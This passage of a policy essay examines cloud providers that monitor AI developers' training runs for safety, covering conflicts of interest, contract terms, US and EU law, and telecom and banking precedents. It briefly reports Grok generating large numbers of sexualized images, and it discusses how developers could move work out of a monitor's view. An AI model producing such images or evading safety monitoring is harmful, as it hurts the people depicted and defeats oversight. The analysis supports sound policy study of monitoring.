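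The threat of losing customers therefore protects developers best when compute is plentiful and jobs are easy to move. FTC staff found that conditions were the opposite in late 2023, when developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. SpaceX still described a shortage in June 2026.

### When a barrier helps and when it might not

Economists have long studied suppliers that can pass a customer's information to their own competing business. John Hughes and Jennifer Kao published a model of this problem in 2001, and Chrysovalantou Milliou published one about research in 2004. A much simpler example can show why a barrier might help the public in one case but not in another.

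Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend $6 billion on a new training method. If it can keep the method secret, it will earn $10 billion from it. If its provider's lab copies the whole method, the developer will earn $8 billion less. Let λ be the share of the method that leaks. The developer then earns 10 − 8λ, in billions of dollars, and will do the research only if

10 − 8λ > 6, or λ < 0.5.

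If three-quarters of the method would leak, the developer can expect a return of $4 billion on $6 billion of spending, so it drops the project. An information barrier that stopped the leak would make the research worthwhile again, and users would get a better model.

If only a quarter would leak, the developer would earn $8 billion and do the research even without a barrier. A barrier would still protect its profit but would also keep the method from the provider's lab. Users would have one improved model instead of two and would probably pay more.

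The example leaves out the provider's own research. A provider that expects to copy a customer's work may spend less on new ideas, or it may spend more if what it learns from the customer makes its own experiments more productive. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger in frontier AI, or how much information now leaks from customers to providers.

There are two reasons to favor a barrier even if the leak is small. First, the example treats faster copying as a benefit to users, but a government that monitors training runs for dangerous capabilities may not want those capabilities to spread between labs. Second, a developer can respond to a leak by moving its most original work to data centers where no competitor can watch. Anthropic is already building up Anthropic Direct partly to depend less on its rivals. If safety monitoring gave developers another reason to move, providers would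 miss the most novel jobs.

### Cutting off a rival in the name of safety

A provider with the power to enforce safety rules could hurt a competitor without learning any of its secrets. It could refuse to start a training run, or stop one, and give safety as the reason.

Musk wrote in a post that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison, a software developer, reproduced the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) and remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

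It is unclear whether the right exists in law. The press release did not mention it, and Euronews (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the companies' later filings do not include it either. But SpaceX argued to the SEC that it did not have to file the agreements themselves, so outsiders cannot easily check.

In July, Musk was more reassuring when a user suggested that SpaceX could ruin Anthropic by removing it from SpaceX's servers. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克对这家公司态度大变，称搞垮它不是我的风格* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch, he promised never to cut off a competitor's service in a way that would seriously hurt it. This is only one person's promise, and in May Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, had named Musk's changes of mind as the main risk to the deal, which he gave an 80 percent chance of lasting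 two years.

Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can give notice without a reason, but a safety reason would still be useful to a provider in its position. It might allow the provider to act at once instead of waiting 90 days, or to act during a period when neither side may give notice. Other customers might also be less alarmed by a safety decision than by the eviction of a competitor. If the law required providers to stop dangerous training runs, a developer would find it harder to win compensation for a wrongful stop.

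Less drastic steps would be harder to detect. A provider could pause a rival's job while it asked more questions, or treat an unclear classifier result as a warning for a rival's job but as a false alarm for its own. Each decision might look reasonable by itself, and only someone who could compare the treatment of all customers, including the provider's own lab, would see the pattern.

An information barrier gives some protection against this, because monitoring staff who do not know when Grok's next version is due cannot time a pause to suit the release. The protection fails if an executive who knows the date can give them orders.

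Commercial pressure can also make a provider too lenient. At a rent of $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would lose about $1.4 billion if it suspended Anthropic's service for two weeks. Staff who found a possible violation by a customer that supplied a third of the company's revenue would face great pressure to overlook it. Oracle and CoreWeave have no frontier model of their own to favor, but they could face the same pressure from OpenAI.

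### Checking one's own lab

The pressure to be lenient is probably strongest when a provider checks its own training runs. Google's cloud staff could run the same classifier on Gemini's training as on Anthropic's. But if it flagged a Gemini run, they would have to report their own employer to the government, and Google would bear the full loss from any delay.

Records would also be harder to verify when a provider trains its own models. If Anthropic rents chips from Google, both companies have a copy of the bill, so either could expose a false report by the other. But Google holds all the records when it trains Gemini on its own chips.

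The condition Musk announced for SpaceX's customers shows how easily a provider might apply a double standard. His post was about other companies' AI, but a few months earlier his own chatbot, Grok, had generated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, and regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States had opened investigations, as Euronews reported.

An information barrier is meant to keep customers' secrets from the provider's own AI lab, but it does not ensure that the lab itself is monitored. To check the lab, the monitoring unit needs at least as much access to the lab's jobs as to customers' jobs. It also needs people who can recognize an unusual training run. At Google, many of the best-qualified people work on Gemini, and a Gemini engineer who joined the monitoring unit would see Anthropic's runs too.

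## What do contracts and existing law forbid a provider to do with customer data?

If a Gemini engineer joined Google's monitoring unit and told former colleagues about Anthropic's training runs, Google might be breaching its contract with Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell, because large developers negotiate their contracts in private. But the three largest providers publish standard terms for their other customers, which give some idea of what a provider is willing to promise.

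Before the AI boom, customers were already worried about what cloud providers might do with their data. The Carnegie Endowment policy brief *Commercialization of Customer Data* cites a 2017 news report that Walmart was telling its technology suppliers to leave Amazon's cloud, and a 2020 report that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, gave vague answers about whether the company used cloud customers' confidential information to build competing products.

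### What the three largest providers promise

Amazon Web Services (AWS) treats a customer's content differently from other data. In its Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) promises not to access or use content except to provide the service or comply with the law. Content means the software and data a customer puts on the service and any results computed from them, so it includes a developer's code, training data and model weights. Lu found similar limits at Microsoft and, in less explicit terms, at Google. All three companies also offer encryption that can prevent the provider from accessing a customer's content.

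Providers keep wider rights over everything else, including bills and telemetry.

AWS makes the clearest promise about this other data. In its separate Service Terms, AWS (2026) promises not to use a customer's content or "Individualized Usage Data" to compete with that customer's products. The latter term means data about the use of the service that identifies the customer's account. A bill for 100,000 chips would surely qualify, so under these terms Amazon's cloud staff could not use it to help plan a competing model.

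Google Cloud's *Cloud Privacy Notice*, which took effect in April 2026, does not prohibit Google from using "service data" to compete with its customers. This data includes payments, settings and technical details of how customers use the cloud. Google may use it to improve its services, combine it with information from its other products, and analyze its "product and business operations". The notice limits access to staff and contractors who need the data for their work. A developer that wants a ban on competitive use would have to look for it in Google's confidentiality terms or negotiate one.

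### Could a provider use the data for product strategy?

Customers who accept Microsoft's standard Products and Services Data Protection Addendum (Microsoft, 2025) authorize the company to compile aggregated statistics from usage logs and to calculate statistics about their data, provided that it does not look at the content. Microsoft may use the results for business modeling, such as "forecasting, revenue, capacity planning, and product strategy".

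However, the addendum requires the statistics to be incidental to serving the customer, and it bars Microsoft from using customer data for market research aimed at creating new products. A customer's lawyer could argue that choosing the size of Microsoft's next model has nothing to do with serving that customer, while Microsoft's lawyer could point to the words "product strategy". This uncertainty is a problem for a developer that has to decide in advance whether to trust the provider.

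This wording dates from April 2025. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026), the May 2026 edition kept the limits on market research. Microsoft issued another edition in November 2026, so a new customer should check the clause in that edition.

Aggregation is also weak protection when there are only a few large customers. Suppose two developers rent all of a provider's biggest clusters, and one has announced that it uses 100,000 chips. Anyone who sees the combined total can work out the other's number by subtraction. AWS's promise has the same weakness because it covers only data that identifies an account.

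A customer and AWS might also disagree about whom the promise binds. In the Customer Agreement, "we" means the AWS company that signed the contract, and several clauses mention its affiliates separately. An Amazon AI lab outside that company could argue that the promise did not apply to it. A court might well reject that argument, because AWS would first have to give the lab the data, but a developer would be better protected if the contract named all of Amazon.

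A more basic limitation of the Google and Microsoft documents is that they come largely from privacy law. Google defines service data as personal information, and Microsoft's addendum mainly covers personal data and whatever the customer supplies. The power draw of 100,000 chips is not information about a person, and the provider measures it with its own equipment. The general confidentiality clause in the customer's contract therefore probably determines whether the provider's model team may see these measurements.

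### What a developer could recover

Under AWS's standard terms, neither side is liable to the other for lost profits or lost opportunities, which are the main losses a developer would suffer if a rival copied its work. The terms would exclude the $8 billion in earnings that the developer lost to copying in the earlier example of a $6 billion training method. They also cap most other damages at what the customer paid for the services in question over the previous 12 months.

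Most US customers must take disputes to private arbitration, though either side can ask a court to stop misuse of intellectual property. Customers in the EU have somewhat better terms, because AWS does not limit its liability to them for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

The agreement's confidentiality clause protects only AWS's information. A customer that wants the same protection needs a separate non-disclosure agreement. A developer spending billions of dollars presumably gets one, along with better terms on damages, but a young company with a single promising idea may not.

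A customer would also struggle to find out about a breach. Microsoft commissions security audits from outside firms and in some cases lets customers arrange their own. These audits examine how well Microsoft protects data and are not designed to detect whether someone used a customer's spending figures in a meeting about product plans.

### How Microsoft cut off a customer without reading its files

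In August 2025, the Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired the law firm Covington & Burling and a technical consultancy to investigate.

On September 25, Brad Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. The evidence included the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. Smith said the company had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

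This shows that a provider can enforce its rules without reading a customer's files. But Microsoft did not discover the problem from its records. An earlier review, described in May 2025, found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft said then that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. In September, Smith credited the Guardian's sources with knowing things that Microsoft could not check because of its privacy commitments to customers.

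The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch data center within days of the August article, so it had apparently taken the most important evidence elsewhere before Microsoft acted. A safety monitor that relied on business records would face a similar problem if a developer could move its work to another provider.

This kind of review could also expose a developer that has done nothing wrong, because an investigator who reads invoices and staff emails to check for a dangerous training run could learn about a harmless one.

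Other providers could also act without a new law. AWS's standard terms let it ask customers for information to check that they follow its rules. AWS can also suspend service immediately if it reasonably decides that a customer's use poses a security risk to anyone else. The customer still owes any fees incurred during the suspension.

### Trade secrets

A developer without a good contract might turn to trade-secret law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Act covers misuse as well as theft, so a provider can violate the law by using a secret it obtained under a duty to limit its use.

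A new training method could easily qualify as a trade secret, and the planned size and date of a training run might too. Telemetry is a harder case because the provider made the measurements itself. The developer would have to argue that the readings revealed the developer's own secret and that the provider had a duty not to exploit them. A promise like AWS's would help establish that duty.

The developer also has to prove that misuse was more likely than not. Suppose Google released a model three weeks before Anthropic's next one. Anthropic would need evidence that Google chose the date because of Anthropic's cloud records, and not because the model was ready. The law allows independent discovery, so a similar design would not be enough to prove misuse. The best evidence would be inside Google, and Anthropic would need a plausible case before a court let Anthropic's lawyers look for it.

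If a claim succeeds, the court can order the provider to stop the misuse and can award the developer's losses and the provider's unjust gains. If the misuse was willful and malicious, the court can also award up to twice that amount in additional damages. AWS's exclusion of lost profits applies to every kind of legal claim, so AWS would probably argue that the exclusion limits these damages too.

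Trade-secret law is therefore most useful after an obvious theft, such as an engineer copying files, and much less useful against an executive who makes a slightly better decision because they have seen a rival's compute bill.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law can prohibit competitors from exchanging sensitive information if the exchange harms competition. The main provision, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies to agreements between separate parties. In 1984, in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube*, the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under that section. Section 1 would therefore probably not apply if Google's cloud staff passed Anthropic's records to the Gemini team, because both groups are part of the same company.

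Section 2 of the Act covers a single company's conduct, but a developer would have to show that the provider had monopoly power or a dangerous probability of gaining it. That would be difficult because there are several large providers and several leading developers. The Federal Trade Commission has broader authority to act against unfair methods of competition, but a developer cannot sue under that authority.

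Section 1 is a greater obstacle to Egan and Heim's proposal that providers share customer information with each other. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft exchanged figures on their customers, each would learn about its competitors in both cloud and AI.

US agencies once had a rule of thumb for health care surveys, and other industries used it too. A third party had to collect the figures, which had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25 percent. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. The test would have been hard to meet for frontier training anyway, because so few companies do it and regulators would want current data.

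### The EU's rule for gatekeepers

Article 6(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act fits the problem much better. It bars a "gatekeeper", a very large platform company designated by the European Commission, from using its business users' non-public data to compete with them. The ban includes aggregated data and data that the gatekeeper can infer from those users' activities. It applies to the whole company, so a provider could not avoid it by keeping its AI lab in a different subsidiary.

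The rule grew out of concerns about companies that run a marketplace and also sell on it. In a separate antitrust case, the Commission had objected that Amazon used data from independent sellers to guide its own retail business. In December 2022, Amazon promised that neither its employees nor its automated tools would do this. The inclusion of automated tools matters for cloud companies too, because software that plans data centers could pass information to a model team without anyone opening a customer's file.

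The ban applies only to services that the Commission has listed in a designation decision. Cloud computing is eligible, but the Commission had not designated any cloud service when it opened investigations into AWS and Azure on November 18, 2025. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and its owner is large enough. These user thresholds suit a social network better than a cloud service, whose direct customers are mostly businesses. The Commission can also designate a service that doesn't meet the thresholds, and it opened the two investigations to decide whether to do so.

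It aimed to finish in about 12 months. A company has six months to comply after designation, so if it were designated on that timetable, it would have to comply by around May 2027. The two investigations did not cover Google Cloud or SpaceX.

If the Commission designates AWS or Azure, a developer will no longer have to prove that it lost money or that its billing records were a trade secret. The Commission can investigate on its own initiative and fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. It is less clear whether the ban would protect an American developer that trains a model in an American data center, since the law covers services offered to business users or end users in the EU.

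### What the US Constitution allows

The law also limits what monitoring a government can order. Lu argued that a US rule requiring providers to report compute totals would probably survive a constitutional challenge, but one requiring them to decrypt customers' data probably would not.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and does not normally apply to private companies, but a company can become the government's agent if the law compels it to search. Lu compared monitoring with the rules on child sexual abuse images. Online platforms must report such images if they find them, but federal law does not require them to look, and several courts have held that platforms that search voluntarily are not government agents. The 2024 draft rule on training runs similarly required providers to report what they knew. A duty to inspect customers' jobs could make providers government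 agents.

Even the government can lawfully search a customer's information without a warrant if the customer has no reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that callers have no such expectation for the numbers they dial, because the telephone company records them for its own business. Lu put compute purchases and usage logs in the same category. Encrypted training data is closer to the contents of a call, and in more recent cases the Court has been reluctant to let the government search digital records just because a company holds them.

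Lu also pointed out a difficulty with automated monitoring. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that investigators went too far when they opened files that a platform's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others have allowed it. To reduce the constitutional risk, a provider might have its staff review each flagged training run before the government looked at the underlying data. But that would increase the commercial risk, because more people at a competing company would see the developer's work.

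The First Amendment argument concerns the provider's own rights. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts if this is not too burdensome. A count of operations is a plain fact, but an opinion on whether a model could help hackers is not. Lu argued that making a provider write decryption software would go further, by forcing it to express a view on privacy that contradicts its promises to customers. Apple and the FBI fought over a similar question in 2016, when the FBI wanted help to unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could settle the question.

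Lu's argument about decryption software seems the weaker of the two. Companies often write software to comply with laws, and few people would call a payroll program's tax calculation a political statement. If a public promise could make software protected speech, a company could escape many regulations by publicly opposing them. Since 1994, federal law has required telephone companies to build networks that allow lawful wiretaps. Congress exempted them from decrypting messages when they don't have the keys, but that exemption comes from the statute.

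The Fourth Amendment argument is stronger, though most of the cases Lu relies on concern individuals' phones, emails and movements. Courts give businesses less privacy protection, especially in industries with a history of close regulation. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of car junkyards, and Congress might try to treat frontier training the same way. That might fail, because in 2015 the Court refused to extend the exception to hotels and said it had recognized only four such industries.

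Congress could avoid much of the dispute by ordering developers to give evidence directly to a regulator. The provider would then not have to write decryption software. The developer could still object to an unreasonable search, but it would not have to show its methods to a competitor.

Neither amendment would stop a provider from using lawfully collected information in its own AI business. The Constitution also gives the least protection to compute totals and dates, which are among the facts most useful to a rival. Lu's advice to limit reports to such figures would protect a developer's code and data but would do little to hide the developer's plans.

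### When a law overrides the contract

AWS and Microsoft both promise confidentiality except where the law requires disclosure. If Congress ordered them to report large training runs, they could comply without breaking their contracts. AWS would still be bound by its promise not to use customers' usage data to compete with them, but it can change its standard terms by posting a new version on its website. A developer that uses another provider might have no such promise.

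A monitoring law would also create records that current standard terms were not written to cover. Google keeps most types of service data for no more than 180 days, which may be too short for a safety investigation. A developer's written explanation of an unusual training run may not count as content under AWS's definition, because the developer would send it to the monitoring staff rather than upload it for processing. It might count as usage data, but that should be clear to the developer before any dispute reaches arbitration.

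The wording of the law could affect a developer's rights for a long time. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered trade secrets that Monsanto had given the government to get its pesticides approved. The Court held that Monsanto could have a claim to compensation for information it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for information it submitted after Congress made clear that the government could use it when judging competitors' products.

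A law that only ordered providers to collect and report information would leave open what they could do with their own copies. Congress could settle this with a purpose limitation, a clause allowing providers to use the information only for safety monitoring. Since 1996, US telephone companies have been under a similar rule for information they receive from competing carriers.

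## What happened when telephone networks carried their rivals' traffic?

The telephone rule of 1996 came after American regulators had spent about thirty years trying to control companies that owned the phone network and also competed with the businesses that depended on it.

A phone company that rents lines from a larger competitor reveals much of its business to that competitor. Each order gives the address of a household the smaller company has won. The number of orders shows how fast it is growing, and the capacity it rents between cities shows how much traffic it expects. If it wants to put its own equipment in the larger company's buildings, it has to ask well in advance, which reveals the towns it plans to enter next. A cloud provider similarly learns about a developer's plans from the developer's orders for chips.

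### The separate subsidiary

In the 1960s, companies such as IBM began to sell computing over telephone lines. The phone companies wanted to do the same, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) worried that they would abuse their control of the local lines. *People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission* (1990), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes two dangers. A phone company could give competitors worse connections than it gave its own computing business. It could also hide that business's costs in the bills of ordinary callers, who had no other phone company to choose.

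The FCC's Computer II decision of 1980 dealt with both dangers by requiring AT&T, whose local companies then served most American telephones, to sell "enhanced" services through a separate subsidiary. Enhanced services, such as voicemail, combined communication with data processing. The FCC's *Computer III Remand Proceedings* (1990) lists the conditions. The subsidiary could not own transmission lines and had to rent them at published rates. It needed its own officers, accounts, technical staff and marketing, and AT&T's phone companies could not write software for it. After AT&T gave up its 22 local companies in 1984, the FCC applied similar rules to their new owners, the seven regional "Bell companies."

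Separation made unfair treatment easier to detect. If IBM waited three weeks for a line that the subsidiary got in three days, anyone with access to the two orders could see the difference.

Computer II also had rules on information. Unlike an information barrier, they let AT&T give its subsidiary information about phone customers, as long as it gave independent competitors the same information at the same time and on the same terms. That helped competitors sell services to AT&T's callers. A similar rule would seriously harm AI developers, because if Google's cloud staff told the Gemini team about Anthropic's training plans, Google would have to send the plans to OpenAI as well.

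### Why the FCC changed its mind

In August 1985, 14 months after it had finished applying separation to the Bell companies, the FCC proposed to drop it, and did so in its 1986 Computer III decision. The FCC argued that duplicate offices and staff raised prices and kept useful products off the market. Its main example was a voice message system that AT&T had developed in the early 1980s. AT&T asked for an exemption to sell the system through its local phone companies but did not get one, and according to the FCC, nothing equivalent reached the public. The Ninth Circuit accepted that separation had costs, but noted that the FCC had not measured them and that the voice message system was the only concrete example in the record.

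Computer III replaced separation with rules of conduct. The Bell companies had to give competitors connections as good as those their own services used, announce changes to the network, and report every quarter on how quickly and how well they served competitors. The FCC relied on accounting rules to keep the cost of new services out of phone bills. A Bell company's sales staff could see records of a customer's phone network use unless the customer objected, while an independent competitor could see them only if the customer asked the Bell company to release them.

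The Ninth Circuit threw out the decision in 1990 because the FCC had recently said that accounting rules could not prevent cost-shifting and had not given a good reason for changing its mind. In response, the FCC capped phone rates with a formula based on inflation, so that a Bell company could no longer raise them simply by reporting higher costs. It also required yearly outside audits and sent its own staff to inspect the books.

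In *The People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), the Ninth Circuit accepted these protections but sent the case back again because the FCC had scaled down its plan to open the network to competitors without reconsidering whether the change made separation necessary. The Bell companies continued to run the new services inside their phone businesses under waivers, despite losing twice in court.

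The audits did find apparent abuses. In one case, the FCC tentatively concluded that a purchasing company owned by NYNEX, the Bell company for New York and New England, had overcharged NYNEX's phone companies by $118.5 million between 1984 and 1988. In an October 1990 settlement, NYNEX reduced the costs it could recover from callers and paid about $1.4 million to the Treasury, and the FCC dropped the case without a finding of wrongdoing. The auditors had invoices and prices to examine, but a cloud company does not issue an invoice when a manager passes a customer's plans to its AI lab.

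Most of these rules have since ended. The FCC's *Data Practices, Computer III Further Remand* (2013) ended the reporting requirements for the Bell companies' network access plans. An order of December 28, 2015 removed the remaining duty to give enhanced-service competitors access to the network, according to JSI, a telecoms consultancy, and Connecting Utah, a state website. The FCC (2025) later announced that it was deleting another 386 old rules, some dating from the breakup of AT&T. The 1996 rule on competitors' information is still in force because it is part of a statute, which only Congress can repeal.

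### A rule about purpose

That rule is section 222(b) of the Communications Act. Section 222, published as govinfo's *Privacy of customer information*, gives every carrier a general duty to protect confidential information about other carriers, equipment makers and customers. Subsection (b) adds that a carrier that receives proprietary information from another carrier for the purpose of providing a telecommunications service may use it "only for such purpose" and not for its own marketing.

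The subsection assumes that the carrier will have the information and limits what it may do with it. It does not require separate companies or even separate staff. An important test came when Verizon, then the main local phone company in parts of Florida and many other states, began losing customers to cable companies that offered phone service.

A customer who switched usually wanted to keep the same phone number, so the cable company or a partner had to ask Verizon to transfer it. According to the FCC's *Bright House Networks, LLC, et al. v. Verizon California, Inc., et al* (2008), each request identified the customer and the carrier making the request, and gave the date and time when Verizon should disconnect the line. The standard process took three days, so Verizon always had at least three days' notice that it was about to lose a customer.

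Around the summer of 2007, Verizon started using the requests to keep these customers. Its staff began with all pending disconnections and removed people who were leaving for other reasons, such as moving house, and those who had contacted Verizon themselves. The remaining customers were switching to competitors with their own networks. Verizon contacted them by express mail, email or recorded phone message, sometimes within 24 hours of a request, and offered discounts and American Express reward cards. If a customer agreed to stay, Verizon canceled the transfer and entered a code in the industry's shared database that the new company could not override.

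The cable company Bright House Networks told Florida regulators in its *Complaint and Request for Emergency Relief Against Verizon Florida, LLC* (2007) that it had lost between 500 and 1,000 new customers this way in several months, and it put the lost revenue at more than $2 million over the next several years. Bright House, Comcast and Time Warner then complained to the FCC in February 2008. The FCC's enforcement staff recommended rejecting the main claim, but the commissioners overruled the staff in June and ordered Verizon to stop.

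Verizon had argued that it needed to know about each disconnection, if only to stop billing. The commissioners agreed, but pointed out that Verizon was also using the fact that the customer was going to a competitor. Verizon also said that its sales staff did not look at the competitor's name or mention it to customers. The commissioners replied that Verizon had still used the information to decide whom to contact. By the same reasoning, a cloud company's executive who moves a launch date because of a customer's training schedule has used that schedule, even if the executive never repeats it.

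The harder argument concerned consumers, who were getting discounts. An economist hired by Verizon estimated that the program would be worth $75 million to $79 million to phone customers over five years. The FCC had already accepted in 1999 that such offers might help some people in the short term, but concluded that they would do more harm by weakening competition. Chairman Kevin Martin dissented. He called the offers a form of aggressive competition and objected that cable companies used similar tactics to keep their television customers.

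### What the court decided

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ban in *Verizon California, Inc. v. FCC* (2009). The main dispute was whether section 222(b) covered only information that a carrier received to provide its own service. Verizon said it did, and that these requests helped the cable companies provide theirs. The judges admitted that Verizon's reading was the first one that came to mind, but they found the wording open enough for the FCC's reading to be reasonable. At the time, courts had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

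The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. If Congress copied section 222(b) into a law on compute providers, a court would interpret the words itself, and the provider might win. Congress would do better to state that the limit applies to all information a provider obtains through monitoring, whoever benefits from the service.

The same law would have to define whom it protects. Verizon also argued that the partners of two cable companies did not count as telecommunications carriers, because they served only their own affiliates. The judges found this question closer but again sided with the FCC. A developer that rents its chips through a broker could face a similar dispute if the law protected only a provider's direct customers.

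The judges thought the ban was justified because of what FCC lawyers called the "two-masters problem". Verizon was responsible for completing each transfer for its competitor while it was also trying to persuade the customer to cancel it. There was no evidence that Verizon delayed transfers on purpose, but there was evidence that the marketing had led to errors in some. The judges also rejected Verizon's claim that the ban violated its freedom of speech, partly because Verizon could try to win the customer back as soon as the transfer was complete. Florida's regulators had made another phone company, BellSouth, wait ten days.

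### Why the misuse was easy to detect

Verizon could not benefit from the information without contacting someone outside the company. A customer who had just signed up with Bright House would receive a letter from Verizon within days and could tell Bright House about it. When Verizon canceled a transfer that Bright House had requested, Verizon's computers automatically notified Bright House. Hundreds of such cases in a few months made a coincidence very unlikely.

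Verizon was also fairly open about the program, since it believed the program was legal. It agreed with the cable companies on a joint statement of facts that explained how it built the list of people to contact. Verizon would presumably have explained much less if it had thought it was breaking the law.

Even with such good evidence, the order against Verizon came about a year after the program started. It required Verizon to stop and left any claim for damages to a later proceeding. Within a year, an AI developer whose plans had leaked might have released the model and started training the next one.

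### BT and Openreach

Britain chose a remedy between limiting the purposes for which a company could use information and breaking the company up. BT, the former state monopoly, owned the local lines that competitors such as TalkTalk rented, and it sold phone and broadband service to the same households. In September 2005, BT gave the communications regulator, Ofcom, more than 230 binding undertakings. In return, Ofcom did not refer BT to the Competition Commission, which could have ordered a breakup.

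BT moved the local lines into a new division, Openreach, which opened in January 2006 with its own headquarters and management. Managers' bonuses depended on Openreach's performance instead of BT's. For its main products, Openreach had to offer BT's other divisions and their competitors the same prices and delivery times, through the same ordering systems. BT staff outside Openreach could not see competitors' orders, except executives and support staff in roles listed in the undertakings.

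A new body, the Equality of Access Board, monitored BT's compliance with its undertakings. Three of the board's five members were independent and the other two came from BT. The board investigated complaints, published yearly reports and told Ofcom about non-trivial breaches. It could not fine BT, but Ofcom could enforce the undertakings in court, and a company harmed by a breach could sue.

Some of the breaches the board recorded involved BT employees who could open Openreach's confidential information in computer systems the divisions still shared. BT needed years to separate these systems, and Ofcom agreed to extend some deadlines. An auditor can find this kind of breach by checking who has access to a system, but it is much harder to find out whether seeing a competitor's orders changed an employee's business decisions.

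BT's accounts for the year to March 2006 included £70 million for creating Openreach and complying with the undertakings. Competition increased, with the number of lines on which competitors used their own equipment rising from under 200,000 in the autumn of 2005 to more than 5 million four years later. Separation was probably only part of the reason, because Ofcom had also pushed BT to cut the rent on those lines.

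By 2016, Ofcom thought the rules had worked fairly well for everyday orders, but BT could still favor its own interests when deciding where to build new networks. Sky, TalkTalk and Vodafone wanted BT to sell Openreach. Ofcom preferred legal separation, partly because a sale would have been slow and expensive and would have complicated BT's pension obligations. BT agreed in March 2017. Openreach became a company with its own staff and a mostly independent board, though BT still owns it and sets its overall budget.

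The 2017 agreement also covered competitors' plans. Openreach has to consult its customers about large investments, and in the first phase they can discuss ideas with Openreach in confidence, without BT learning of them. In 2018, Openreach planned to bring fiber to 3 million homes and businesses by the end of 2020. By 2021, its target was 25 million by the end of 2026. Separation may have contributed to this increase, but Openreach also faced new competitors building their own fiber networks, and Ofcom had given it more freedom over prices.

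### How much of this applies to cloud providers

Section 222(b) protects companies that have to give information to a competitor. Bright House, for example, could not transfer a phone number without telling Verizon. Developers have more choice because they can compare compute providers and negotiate contracts. They would lose that choice if the law required every provider to monitor large training runs, and the FCC's argument for a purpose limitation would then apply to them almost exactly.

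The limit would have to last much longer than Verizon's, because a number transfer stops being secret after a few days. The size of a training run can stay sensitive until the model is released, and the training method may stay sensitive for years afterward.

Openreach's rule on equal terms would also help reduce the risk that a provider is strict with competitors and lenient with its own lab. Google could require the Gemini team to reserve chips through the same system as Anthropic, make the same declarations about each training run and answer the same follow-up questions. A regulator could then compare how the monitoring unit treated the two teams.

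The comparison would be much weaker than in telecoms, because Openreach handled millions of lines while a cloud company hosts only a few frontier training runs a year. Suppose a provider pauses two of its customers' five large runs and none of its own lab's four. If the provider had chosen two of the nine runs at random, both would have been customers' runs with a probability of

(5 × 4) / (9 × 8) ≈ 0.28.

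A regulator would have to read the reasons for each pause and judge whether they made sense, because a pattern that would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time could not prove bias.

Separation would probably harm cloud companies too. Google designs its own AI chips and can plan them around what Gemini needs, just as the Bell companies wanted to build new services into their networks. Ending that coordination to protect customers' secrets could make both the chips and the models worse.

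The biggest difference is that misuse by a compute provider would be harder to detect. Verizon sent its letters to hundreds of people who had no reason to keep quiet, whereas a compute provider can use a developer's secrets without contacting anyone. A suspiciously timed release would prove little, because a lab that releases a model every two months has about a one-in-three chance of releasing one in the three weeks before any given date.

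A borrowed research idea could be even harder to trace. A Gemini researcher who heard that Anthropic had committed 100,000 chips to a new training method might cancel two experiments with other methods, without needing to copy a file or send a message. By contrast, a bank employee who trades on a client's secret leaves a record of the trade.

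## Do information barriers inside banks work?

Suppose a German manufacturer wants to buy a smaller competitor and asks its bank for a loan. The bank's loan officers learn about the plan weeks before the public does. The competitor's shares trade at €20, and the manufacturer intends to offer €26. The bank also has a proprietary trading desk, which buys and sells shares with the bank's own money. If the traders heard about the loan and bought a million shares, the bank would make about €6 million at the expense of shareholders who sold too early.

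Lawmakers have dealt with this conflict in different ways. The US Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banking from investment banking, but Congress repealed the separation in 1999. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Volcker Rule banned proprietary trading by US banks with insured deposits, though they may still buy and sell shares to serve customers who want to trade. The EU considered a similar ban, but its member states could not agree on one, so it relied on information barriers.

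Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a bank may trade a company's shares while its loan officers hold the company's secrets, if an effective barrier keeps those secrets from the traders. A bank that wants to keep trading therefore has good reason to set up a barrier, whether or not the barrier works well.

### The parts of a barrier

In 1988, after several insider-trading scandals on Wall Street, Congress required US brokers to have written procedures against the misuse of clients' secrets. A joint memorandum from the New York Stock Exchange and NASD, then the brokers' main self-regulatory body, described the minimum parts of an adequate barrier (NASD, 1991).

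The first part divides the staff into two groups. Loan officers and merger advisers, who regularly receive clients' secrets, work on what bankers call the private side, while traders and salespeople work on the public side. NASD wanted the two groups to have separate premises, records and computer support.

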